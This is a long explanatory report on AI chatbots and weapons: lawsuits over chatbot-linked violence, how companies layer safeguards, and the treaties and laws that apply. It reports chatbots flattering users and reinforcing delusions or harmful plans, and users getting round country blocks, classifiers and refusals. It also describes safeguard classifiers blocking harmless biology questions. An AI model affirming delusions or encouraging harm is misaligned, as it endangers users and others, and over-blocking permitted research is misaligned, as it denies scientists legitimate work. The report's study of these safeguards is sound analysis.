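Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Plaintiffs in a Florida State case therefore describe ChatGPT as an active product that shapes conversations, and allege that OpenAI tested its GPT-4o model inadequately, according to The Decoder. A judge would first have to accept that the alleged defect is in a product. Courts have usually been unwilling to treat the ideas in a book as products, but a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users looks more like a design choice than an idea.

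In a negligence claim, the plaintiff has to prove that the company owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI says it could not have known what the Florida State gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Its argument that the information was public also helps it on causation, because a gunman who could have found the same facts in minutes would probably have gone ahead without ChatGPT.

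The Connecticut and Miami suits are less about information. The first concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. The estate's suit was reportedly the first wrongful death case to connect a chatbot to a homicide (So, 2025, *ChatGPT encouraged matricide, claims San Francisco suit against OpenAI, Microsoft*). Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT had affirmed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and had tried to poison him through his car's vents.

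According to O'Brien (2026), in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*, the suit against Google alleges that Gemini sent a 36-year-old man on a mission to cause a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport. He did not carry it out before his death. The defence that the facts were public does not answer claims like these, because the plaintiffs argue that the chatbot supplied or strengthened the motive. Uplift trials don't measure this effect, since the researchers assign the goal.

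#### Did OpenAI have to warn the police?

American law generally does not require people to prevent a stranger's crime. One exception comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case about a psychotherapist whose patient threatened, and later killed, a particular woman. OpenAI argues that it does not have the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist".

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say OpenAI knew about the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to tell the authorities (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School*, 2026). They also allege that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account to Canadian police, while OpenAI says its reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning" (EconoTimes, *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*).

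OpenAI is right that it does not know its users as a therapist knows a patient, and a broad duty to report would produce more cases like the Brazilian farmer's. But the Tumbler Ridge claim is stronger than the Florida State one if the plaintiffs can prove that someone at OpenAI had read the chats and wanted to call the police, because the company would then have had specific knowledge about one person. The reports about the Brazilian farmer and the Florida man show that OpenAI can alert the police when it decides to, though a voluntary practice does not by itself create a legal duty.

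#### Free speech and the right court

OpenAI also argues that conversations with AI deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). American courts have seldom held publishers or game makers responsible for a customer's violence. In one exception, *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a suit over a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded for the purposes of that case that it meant to help criminals. The comparison with books is imperfect because a chatbot, unlike a book, can tailor its answer to one person's question about a specific plan.

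OpenAI's lawyers argued in September that any case over the Tumbler Ridge shooting belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). But the province is itself now one of the plaintiffs. Its premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits, saying the company had walked away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

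#### State action

In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the Florida State shooting. He said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". Because it is not a person, prosecutors would have to prove that the company or someone in it committed a crime, and most serious crimes require some degree of knowledge or intent. A civil case requires less proof. *State sues big tech giant claiming it hawked harmful product* (Hooker, 2026) reports that a state sued OpenAI in June for negligence and violating product liability law.

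### Why the record is incomplete

Chat logs become public mainly when police seize a device and prosecutors or plaintiffs quote from it. Someone who gave up after a refusal, deleted the conversations or ran an open-weight model at home may leave nothing for the police to find. AI companies see more, but they don't report most of it, as with the accounts OpenAI suspended over questions about poisons and biological weapons. Livelsberger, Bartkus and Van Rootselaar all died in or just after their attacks, so no criminal trial will examine what they got from a chatbot.

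Attackers therefore probably use AI more often than the known cases suggest, but those cases can also make AI seem more helpful to attackers than it is. More than a billion people use these systems. If a third of a country's adults talk to chatbots, about a third of its attackers would have done so too, even if the chatbots helped none of them.

To show that AI made a difference, investigators would need to know what the suspect asked, whether the answer was correct, whether the suspect acted on it, and what the suspect had found or could have found elsewhere. Even the Seoul court, which had Kim's conversations with ChatGPT, said that Kim had learned about the risk of death from ChatGPT "and other platforms".

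Plaintiffs and OpenAI also have reasons to quote the logs selectively, with plaintiffs choosing ChatGPT's worst answers and OpenAI counting its refusals. In early December a federal judge refused to keep all of Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, so outsiders may be able to check both accounts against what ChatGPT told her.

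## How do AI companies restrict weapons-related use, and how well does it work?

AI companies restrict weapons-related use with several layers of protection, from written rules to checks on who the customer is. Nearly all the public evidence of how well these protections work comes from Anthropic. Its classifiers kept some risky virus research away from its stronger models, but most of the toxin research it later reported went ahead. None of these protections works reliably for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can change it.

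### The layers

A usage policy lists what customers may not do. Anthropic's policy prohibits designing or developing weapons. It lets the company close an account without proving a crime, but it can't stop anyone from typing a request.

Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, by giving it examples of them and rewarding it for declining after it has learned from large amounts of text. This works best against people who ask openly. In an Iranian hacking operation that Anthropic disrupted, Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when individual requests looked harmless.

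A safeguard classifier is a smaller, separate model that checks the main model's requests and answers in real time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company builds one. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules that separates permitted from restricted content, produce training examples from it, and then train and test the classifier. Because the classifier is separate, the company can tighten or loosen it without retraining the main model.

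Account monitoring can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. Investigators can compare months of activity, ban accounts and warn governments or other companies. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for leaked logins and jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). Monitoring depends on keeping records, so in June 2026 Anthropic began requiring that all traffic on its strongest models be stored for 30 days, even for business customers. Some of those customers have good reasons to want nothing stored. The company is developing a system that would run the checks on data the customer holds, and until it is ready, some security firms may keep their existing no-storage arrangements, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

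Anthropic blocks access to Claude from countries where it does not offer the model, including China and Russia. The blocks are meant to deny Claude to state programmes whose purpose the company could not judge from conversations, but they also apply to every honest scientist in those countries. Many of the people in the weapons and biology cases that Anthropic published in September had got around the blocks, which evidently do more to slow determined users than to stop them.

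Trusted access programmes relax the restrictions for vetted customers. Anthropic's staff check whether an organisation is legitimate, follows the company's policies and protects its information. These checks provide evidence about the person asking, which a classifier lacks. After its biological cases, Anthropic concluded that trusted access was "the only safe way" to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. But a dangerous person can work at a respectable institution, as the FBI believes the perpetrator of the 2001 anthrax attacks did. Vetting may also favour large, well-known laboratories over small ones with less paperwork.

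### When stronger protection applies

Developers reserve their strictest safeguards for models that reach a certain level of capability. Anthropic first activated its "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) measures for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific or technical background develop CBRN weapons. In a company trial, people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and those using Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than those with only the internet. Nobody tried to carry out the plans, so the decision was precautionary.

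The lower level, ASL-2, includes refusal training and a channel for reporting flaws. ASL-3 adds real-time classifiers, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, manual vetting of anyone exempt from the classifiers, and stronger security against theft of the model's weights. This security matters because a thief could run the model without the other protections.

In February 2026 Anthropic published its first risk report under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets these rules. It plans to publish one every three to six months, covering all its models, including those it runs only internally. For each threat, Anthropic estimates both how much risk its models add to the risk from other developers' models and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The second estimate is a better guide to the danger the public faces, because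 the added risk shrinks whenever a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

Anthropic currently has two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for new ones, with a wide gap between them. In June, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

OpenAI and Google have similar systems. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in 2025, a model reaches "High" if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. The higher "Critical" level also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI was still testing its models against both levels in 2026. The 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets a "critical capability level" for models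 that could help people with low to medium resources cause severe additional harm with CBRN weapons. Google has to review the case for safety before it makes such a model generally available. All three companies decide for themselves whether their models have reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

### One model under two names

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its first Mythos model only to selected partners working on defensive cybersecurity. In June, it released the next version as two products built on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 is sold to everyone and has strict classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, while Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of those classifiers and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic previously had to release or withhold a whole model, but can now limit access to its dangerous capabilities by customer.

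When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, a less capable model answers it (Opus 4.8 at launch, Opus 5 by August). The user usually still gets a good answer, so a mistaken block is less disruptive than a refusal would be. But Anthropic also treats Opus 5 as having reached CB-1. Switching models therefore withholds only Fable's extra ability, and Opus 5's own safeguards still have to stop requests for help with known weapons.

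Anthropic kept the arrangement for version 5.2 in November. Biologists can apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program, which also offers versions of Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards.

### What the classifiers stopped

The avian influenza case is the best evidence that a classifier reduced the help someone got. Classifiers on the stronger models confined the researcher to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. In February, Sonnet 4 was the most capable model that Anthropic still ran with only ASL-2 protection. Anthropic itself judged that these models gave mostly clerical help, but this fits what is known about them.

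The chikungunya case is less encouraging because the platform those researchers used began using other developers' more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic's classifier changed which model answered, so its effect on the danger depends on how capable the replacement was.

The toxin projects mostly passed because Anthropic had aimed the classifier at novices and known weapons, not at experts designing new molecules. A classifier broad enough to block these projects would also have blocked research into painkillers. Fable 5's classifier covers toxicology and molecular design, but it sends those requests to Opus 5, so a toxin researcher who already used an Opus model would notice no difference.

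Classifiers for conventional weapons are newer. Shortly before its September report, which described the rocket group in Yemen, Anthropic launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, but it published no results for them. In Vals AI's tests, no classifier blocked any of the requests for help with drone targeting, which suggests that other developers are behind Anthropic.

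Tests of resistance to jailbreaks have mostly concerned hacking. Before Fable 5's launch, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of requests, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to develop that it can catch them before they are widely used.

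### Missed misuse and blocked science

A classifier can miss a dangerous request or block a harmless one, and reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5 because it thought that missing a weapons project could be catastrophic. Users complained that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

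At launch, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average. They could still have blocked nearly every biologist, because most people use the model for something else. In a small, informal outside test, the launch version blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, while Opus 4.8 answered every one. Since the classifiers blocked more of the high-school questions, they were evidently responding to the subject more than to the danger.

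In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, and biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests. The company says it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful content and dual-use research, but it announced no figure for how much the classifier missed. A hypothetical example shows why that figure matters. Suppose users send a million biology requests, of which 100 are dangerous.

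| | Broad classifier | Narrower classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 400,000 | 60,000 |
| Dangerous requests missed | 1 | 5 |

The narrower classifier blocks 340,000 fewer harmless requests, an 85% reduction, but misses four more dangerous ones. The change is clearly worth it if those four come from curious students, but it may not be if one comes from a capable group that needs only that answer. Anthropic has published a comparable figure for harmless requests blocked but not for dangerous requests missed, so outsiders can't judge whether it chose the right balance.

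Professional biologists gained least from the August update. Anthropic said Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development because it continued to block requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Three weeks later, in *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026), Anthropic offered researchers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. Subscribers who had not passed the vetting would still get answers from the weaker model to many questions about drug development.

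The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the broad filters by arguing that the alternative to Fable was Opus, not an unrestricted Mythos. If Anthropic had waited for a more precise classifier, biologists would still have used Opus, and everyone else would have had to use it too. This is a good defence of a temporary measure, but it weakens the longer the restrictions last, because the harm from delayed medical research grows and the company has had more time to improve the filter or vet more scientists.

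### Hiring weapons specialists

AI companies need people who can decide what a classifier should block and recognise when an answer is dangerous. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Anthropic was recruiting a policy manager for "Chemical Weapons and High-Yield Explosives", and that OpenAI had a similar job. Axios' *Help wanted* found that by July Anthropic had 32 openings for people to prevent misuse, in fields ranging from nuclear weapons to financial scams, with pay in the middle to upper $200,000s. It also found OpenAI offering $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company regularly hires experts in sensitive fields to test its systems before release, and that job titles name the exact harm to attract the right candidates.

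One objection to hiring weapons specialists is that it brings sensitive knowledge into private firms. The specialists produce lists of what to block, test questions, and records of what a model can do without safeguards. Anyone who stole those files would have an expert's selection of the important facts, which could be more useful than the same facts scattered across the scientific literature. Companies largely set their own rules for protecting this material, whereas governments have long-established rules for handling weapons secrets. Axios adds that talent is going to the private sector instead of government, which could leave officials with too few experts to check what the companies tell them.

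Without specialists, though, the filters would probably miss more dangerous requests and block more harmless ones. The models have already learned a good deal of the relevant science, whoever the company employs. The objection therefore supports strict security and government access to the results more than it supports not hiring specialists.

### Open-weight models

Most of these layers depend on the developer running the model. A person who has downloaded an open-weight model can use it without an account, so the developer can't check their country or identity, monitor their conversations or ban them. They also don't have to run a classifier, since it is a separate program. Refusal training is part of the model, but users can retrain the model to undo it.

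Developers can also copy a closed model's abilities without its restrictions through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic says seven Chinese laboratories have distilled Claude without permission. The company's own research found that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities, including in biology, even when the copied conversations contain little about the subject, but that it does not pass on Claude's safeguards. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and wants governments to act against them, but the finding is plausible because general reasoning is useful in every subject.

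One proposal for open-weight models is to remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit, and the UK's AI Security Institute tried this in 2025. Their filtered models were much harder to retrain to learn about biological weapons, but could still use such information if someone supplied it. Filtering is also a poor way to stop models from helping with drone software, because that work requires ordinary programming and engineering skills.

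Before releasing a model's weights, developers can also test how dangerous it could become if someone retrained it to cause harm. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its staff retrained one to be as capable as possible in biology and concluded that it still fell short of the company's "High" capability threshold. If a model fails such a test, the developer can withhold the weights or delay their release until defences improve. This would lose some of the benefits of openness, and it would only work if other capable developers did the same.

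The remaining option is to control the materials. Anthropic has welcomed American plans to strengthen screening by companies that make DNA to order. Such screening could catch a dangerous order whichever AI model the customer used, but it would not restrict software for missiles or drones.

### Blocking the public while supplying the military

Anthropic bans its ordinary customers from developing weapons, yet American forces used its products in the war with Iran. Anthropic closed the accounts of Russian freelancers who were building attack drones, while Google and OpenAI supply the Pentagon, which does not rule out autonomous weapons. Company restrictions and military use conflict mainly over conventional weapons and surveillance. There is little conflict over chemical and biological weapons, because the United States has renounced them and no supplier proposes to help make them.

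The companies argue that the user matters because an elected government answers to voters, courts and the law of war, while an anonymous customer does not. Google used a version of this argument in February 2025, when it dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons. Its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military use in January 2024 but kept a rule against using its services to develop weapons. Anthropic accepts most military work but refuses to allow two uses, even by the Pentagon.

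Critics on opposite sides object to this position. Human Rights Watch said Google's reversal showed why voluntary principles can't replace binding law, and Senator Warren objected that a promise of "lawful" use barely limits autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's supporters think a supplier should not restrict lawful uses at all.

The companies are right that a state can lawfully do things that a private person can't. But their answer depends on the government being accountable, and by mid-September the Pentagon had still not released its findings on the strike that killed children in Minab.

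The companies also have much less control over how armed forces use their models. Anthropic built Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, to refuse less often when working with classified material. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude, so it could not monitor military use the way it monitors public use, and its two limits on that use depended on the Pentagon keeping to the contract.

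## Which laws and treaties apply, and what do they leave out?

Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons completely, but they bind governments, not AI companies. The rules on military technology mostly concern weapons, so few apply to a language model that helps an officer choose targets. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the largest AI models. These laws cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but leave out most military use. The US Congress has passed no such law, though in June 2026 the federal government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

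### The two conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, make, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins in kinds or amounts that have no peaceful justification. States may not help anyone else do so, and Article IV requires them to prohibit and prevent these activities on their own territory. The Convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

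The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further by requiring its 193 member states to destroy any chemical weapons they have, declare certain chemicals and factories, and admit inspectors from the OPCW. Article VII requires each state to make it a crime for people on its territory, and for its citizens abroad, to do what the Convention forbids.

Because the chemical ban depends on purpose, it covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. Declarations, routine inspections and trade controls depend much more on the schedules, the treaty's lists of chemicals. The nerve agent used to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 was not on any schedule, but using it was already illegal. Governments agreed in November 2019 to add it and related chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020.

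Drug-discovery software such as MegaSyn can predict new molecules faster than any list of controlled chemicals could be updated. Adding thousands of untested predictions to a list would also leave customs officers looking for substances that may not exist. Inspectors may therefore not know to look for a new agent.

### Why the conventions don't reach AI companies

Countries that join a treaty carry it out by passing laws for the people and companies under their control. In the United States, section 229 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly develop, acquire or use a chemical weapon, or to help someone else do so. Another section forbids teaching people to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends a violent federal crime or knows that the student does. A company whose model answers a stranger's question normally has neither that intent nor that knowledge.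 That might change if its staff read the conversation, understood the plan and left the account open.

The US Supreme Court has also read the chemical weapons law as excluding minor cases. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), it refused to apply the law to a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's door handle and car. Most poisonings by individuals therefore remain a matter for ordinary criminal law, whether or not the poisoner used a chatbot.

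Governments could do more under existing treaties. A duty to "prevent" biological weapons arguably includes regulating a model that gives substantial help in making them. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) also requires every state to have effective laws against non-state groups acquiring such weapons. But neither text defines how dangerous a model must be for a government to act, and the drafters were thinking mainly of materials, equipment and people.

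### What the OPCW's experts recommended

The OPCW working group made 16 recommendations in March 2026. It wants the organisation to keep monitoring AI, especially automated laboratories, through periodic assessments, meetings with developers and exercises based on realistic cases. It also wants OPCW staff to keep an up-to-date list of companies that offer synthesis-planning software, paying special attention to products anyone can use without verification, and to warn those companies about the risks.

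The proposed list of misuse indicators would cover accidents as well as crimes, since a user may break the rules through ignorance. The group also recommends hiring data scientists, teaching national authorities to recognise misuse, and pairing countries that have advanced AI skills with countries that are still developing them. It suggests using AI to find ways of making known agents from chemicals that no schedule controls, so that the OPCW can prepare for those methods.

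These steps are modest because the OPCW has no authority over software companies, and a vendor that ignores the OPCW's warning breaks no rule. The list of indicators will be useful only if national authorities adopt it, since they can demand records and make arrests.

In *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides about the report, Hotchkiss and Mousannif stress that the group gave scientific advice and left politics to the OPCW's Director-General and member states. No government appears to have announced a law or formal decision based on the recommendations since March. The OPCW can still begin most of the work, because only the last recommendation, on pairing countries, calls for member states to act alongside its staff.

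### Reviewing new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy instead. States do their own reviews and seldom publish them.

Such a review works best for something with fixed properties, such as a shell whose accuracy engineers can measure. A language model's output depends on the question and the data, and the supplier may replace the model within months, as happened when Maven switched from Claude to other companies' models. Lawyers would have to repeat the review several times a year to cover every new version, or their conclusions would soon apply only to software no longer in use.

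#### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless the weapon is exempt, but it doesn't ban any weapon outright. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

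On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). His national security memorandum, NSPM-11, also requires the armed forces to adopt AI faster and reverses several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements. It isn't publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest known version.

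Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The existing procedures are meant to ensure that a weapon works as expected, stays within a set area, can be shut off and resists tampering.

Yearly reviews are reasonable for a technology that changes this quickly, and an update could make the directive stricter. But the number of people enforcing it may matter as much as its wording. According to the Brennan Center, by March the Pentagon had halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its weapons testing and closed most of its programmes to protect civilians.

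#### Rules for weapons, software for decisions

The Pentagon's reviews and the UN talks focus on weapons. A language model in a targeting system usually isn't a weapon, because a person still makes the decision.

| Rule | What it covers | A language model that recommends targets |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons review | New weapons, means and methods of warfare | Covered only if the state counts the software as one of these |
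| Directive 3000.09, senior review | Autonomous weapons without an exemption | Not covered if a person selects the target |
| UN talks | Lethal autonomous weapons | Not covered if a person selects the target |
| Precautions in attack | Every attack | Covered, because the duty falls on the people who plan the strike |

Only the duty of precaution clearly applies to a system like Maven, and it sets no minimum number of reviewers or review time for each target. A military can therefore use fewer reviewers and give them less time without changing how the law classifies its software.

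One solution would be to change the definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would close part of the gap, but the definition might still exclude tools that only make recommendations. If it included every tool that contributes to a strike, the Pentagon might have to review its mapping and translation software too. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* proposes tightening the terms more modestly, because different groups already use "autonomous weapons" to mean different things.

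Since 2023, diplomatic discussions have expanded to include AI in targeting, planning and intelligence analysis, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute on arms and conflict. The UN General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026 on what military AI means for peace and security. But the United States, China, Russia and Israel declined to sign even a non-binding declaration at a summit on responsible military AI in Spain, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

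### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The formal negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In early September 2026, an expert group finished three years of work with a report that all its members accepted. The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is and affirms that complying with the law requires human judgement and control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the report. The final text omits references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

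Several of those omissions concern known weaknesses of large AI models, whose developers often can't explain or predict a particular answer. But the group's chair said the report requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. His remarks appear in an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

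By then 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 CCW members, about 55% of the membership. At the November conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal changed over the final days from a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on the last morning, the plan was to negotiate an "instrument" with prohibitions and restrictions, and states would decide its legal force later. Russia reportedly still objected, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold favours a treaty, and some of his account relies on talk in the corridors, but the final wording is public.

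The expert group now has a two-year mandate, for 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will decide only at the end whether it is binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended this as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross had called for rules the month before in *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026). It said it "regrets" the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

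The ambassador has a point, since the group previously had to formulate elements of an instrument and now has to draft one. But Russia and the United States can still veto a binding version in 2028, and the November decision gives them no new reason not to.

### Laws on AI developers

Three laws directly regulate the developers of the largest models: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The AI Act is the broadest. New York rewrote the RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely.

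| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties on large models from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with most duties limited to companies with revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California |
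| Main duties | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents | Much the same as California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
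| Power to withdraw a model | Yes | No | No |

Developers can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk as one of four risks they must assess. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements unless the model poses a systemic risk. A large Chinese model offered in Europe would therefore be covered, although the EU can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

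California's law mainly requires disclosure. A company has to publish how it handles catastrophic risk and then do what it said, but it largely chooses its own thresholds. A risk counts as catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, such as by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. The law excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in a "substantially similar" form. This resembles uplift, but depending on how courts read that phrase, it could also exclude a model that gathers scattered public facts into a usable plan.

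The EU law excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It still covers a general model sold to the public if an army also buys it, but not a version built only for an army. California's law excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government", so it wouldn't apply to the Pentagon's lawful use of a model for targeting.

The other large omission is conventional weapons. Neither the EU's four named risks nor California's definition is aimed at a person who uses a model to write guidance software for a rocket. Governments would mainly use sanctions and export rules against the group in Yemen, but these are hard to apply to advice a chatbot gives to someone hiding their location.

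### Federal action in 2026

An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, presumably Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that these interventions amount to a licensing system in practice.

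Export controls normally restrict sales abroad, but American rules can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A company that doesn't know every user's nationality might have to withdraw a model from everyone to comply. Export controls worked within the month, which no treaty or state law could have done, but they were designed for other purposes. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its best product for 19 days has a strong reason to agree to nominally voluntary testing, but there is no published standard for what it has to pass. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

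Members of Congress have proposed putting such powers into law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had passed by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would leave stricter state laws in place.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Status on 4 December 2026 |
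|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Revised version, not law |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval required before an advanced model's release | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for a model's unintended actions against others | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

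The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act may do little about weapons, because it would apply more readily to a model that broke into a company's network by itself than to one that answered a poisoner's question as asked. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to come into effect. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

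Congress is considering military use separately. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer, but a panel's approval does not make them law.

### Should the rules be binding?

Supporters of binding rules point out that a company can drop a voluntary limit whenever it likes, as Google did with its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Opponents can reply that governments change their minds too, and that the Pentagon pressed AI companies to loosen their limits in 2026. That reply is stronger against rules an agency writes for itself, such as Directive 3000.09, than against a statute, which the agency can't rewrite.

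Austria argued at the UN that without common rules, each country will interpret human control in its own way. Russia answered that the law of war already applies fully to autonomous weapons and that each state should choose its own form of control. Russia also thinks these weapons could make it easier to comply with that law. The Minab strike gives some support to Russia's claim that the law already applies, because existing law required the attackers to verify the target. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered the strike, since people approved it. But existing law doesn't settle how much a person must understand about a machine's choice before approving it, and states can avoid that question as long as each decides for itself.

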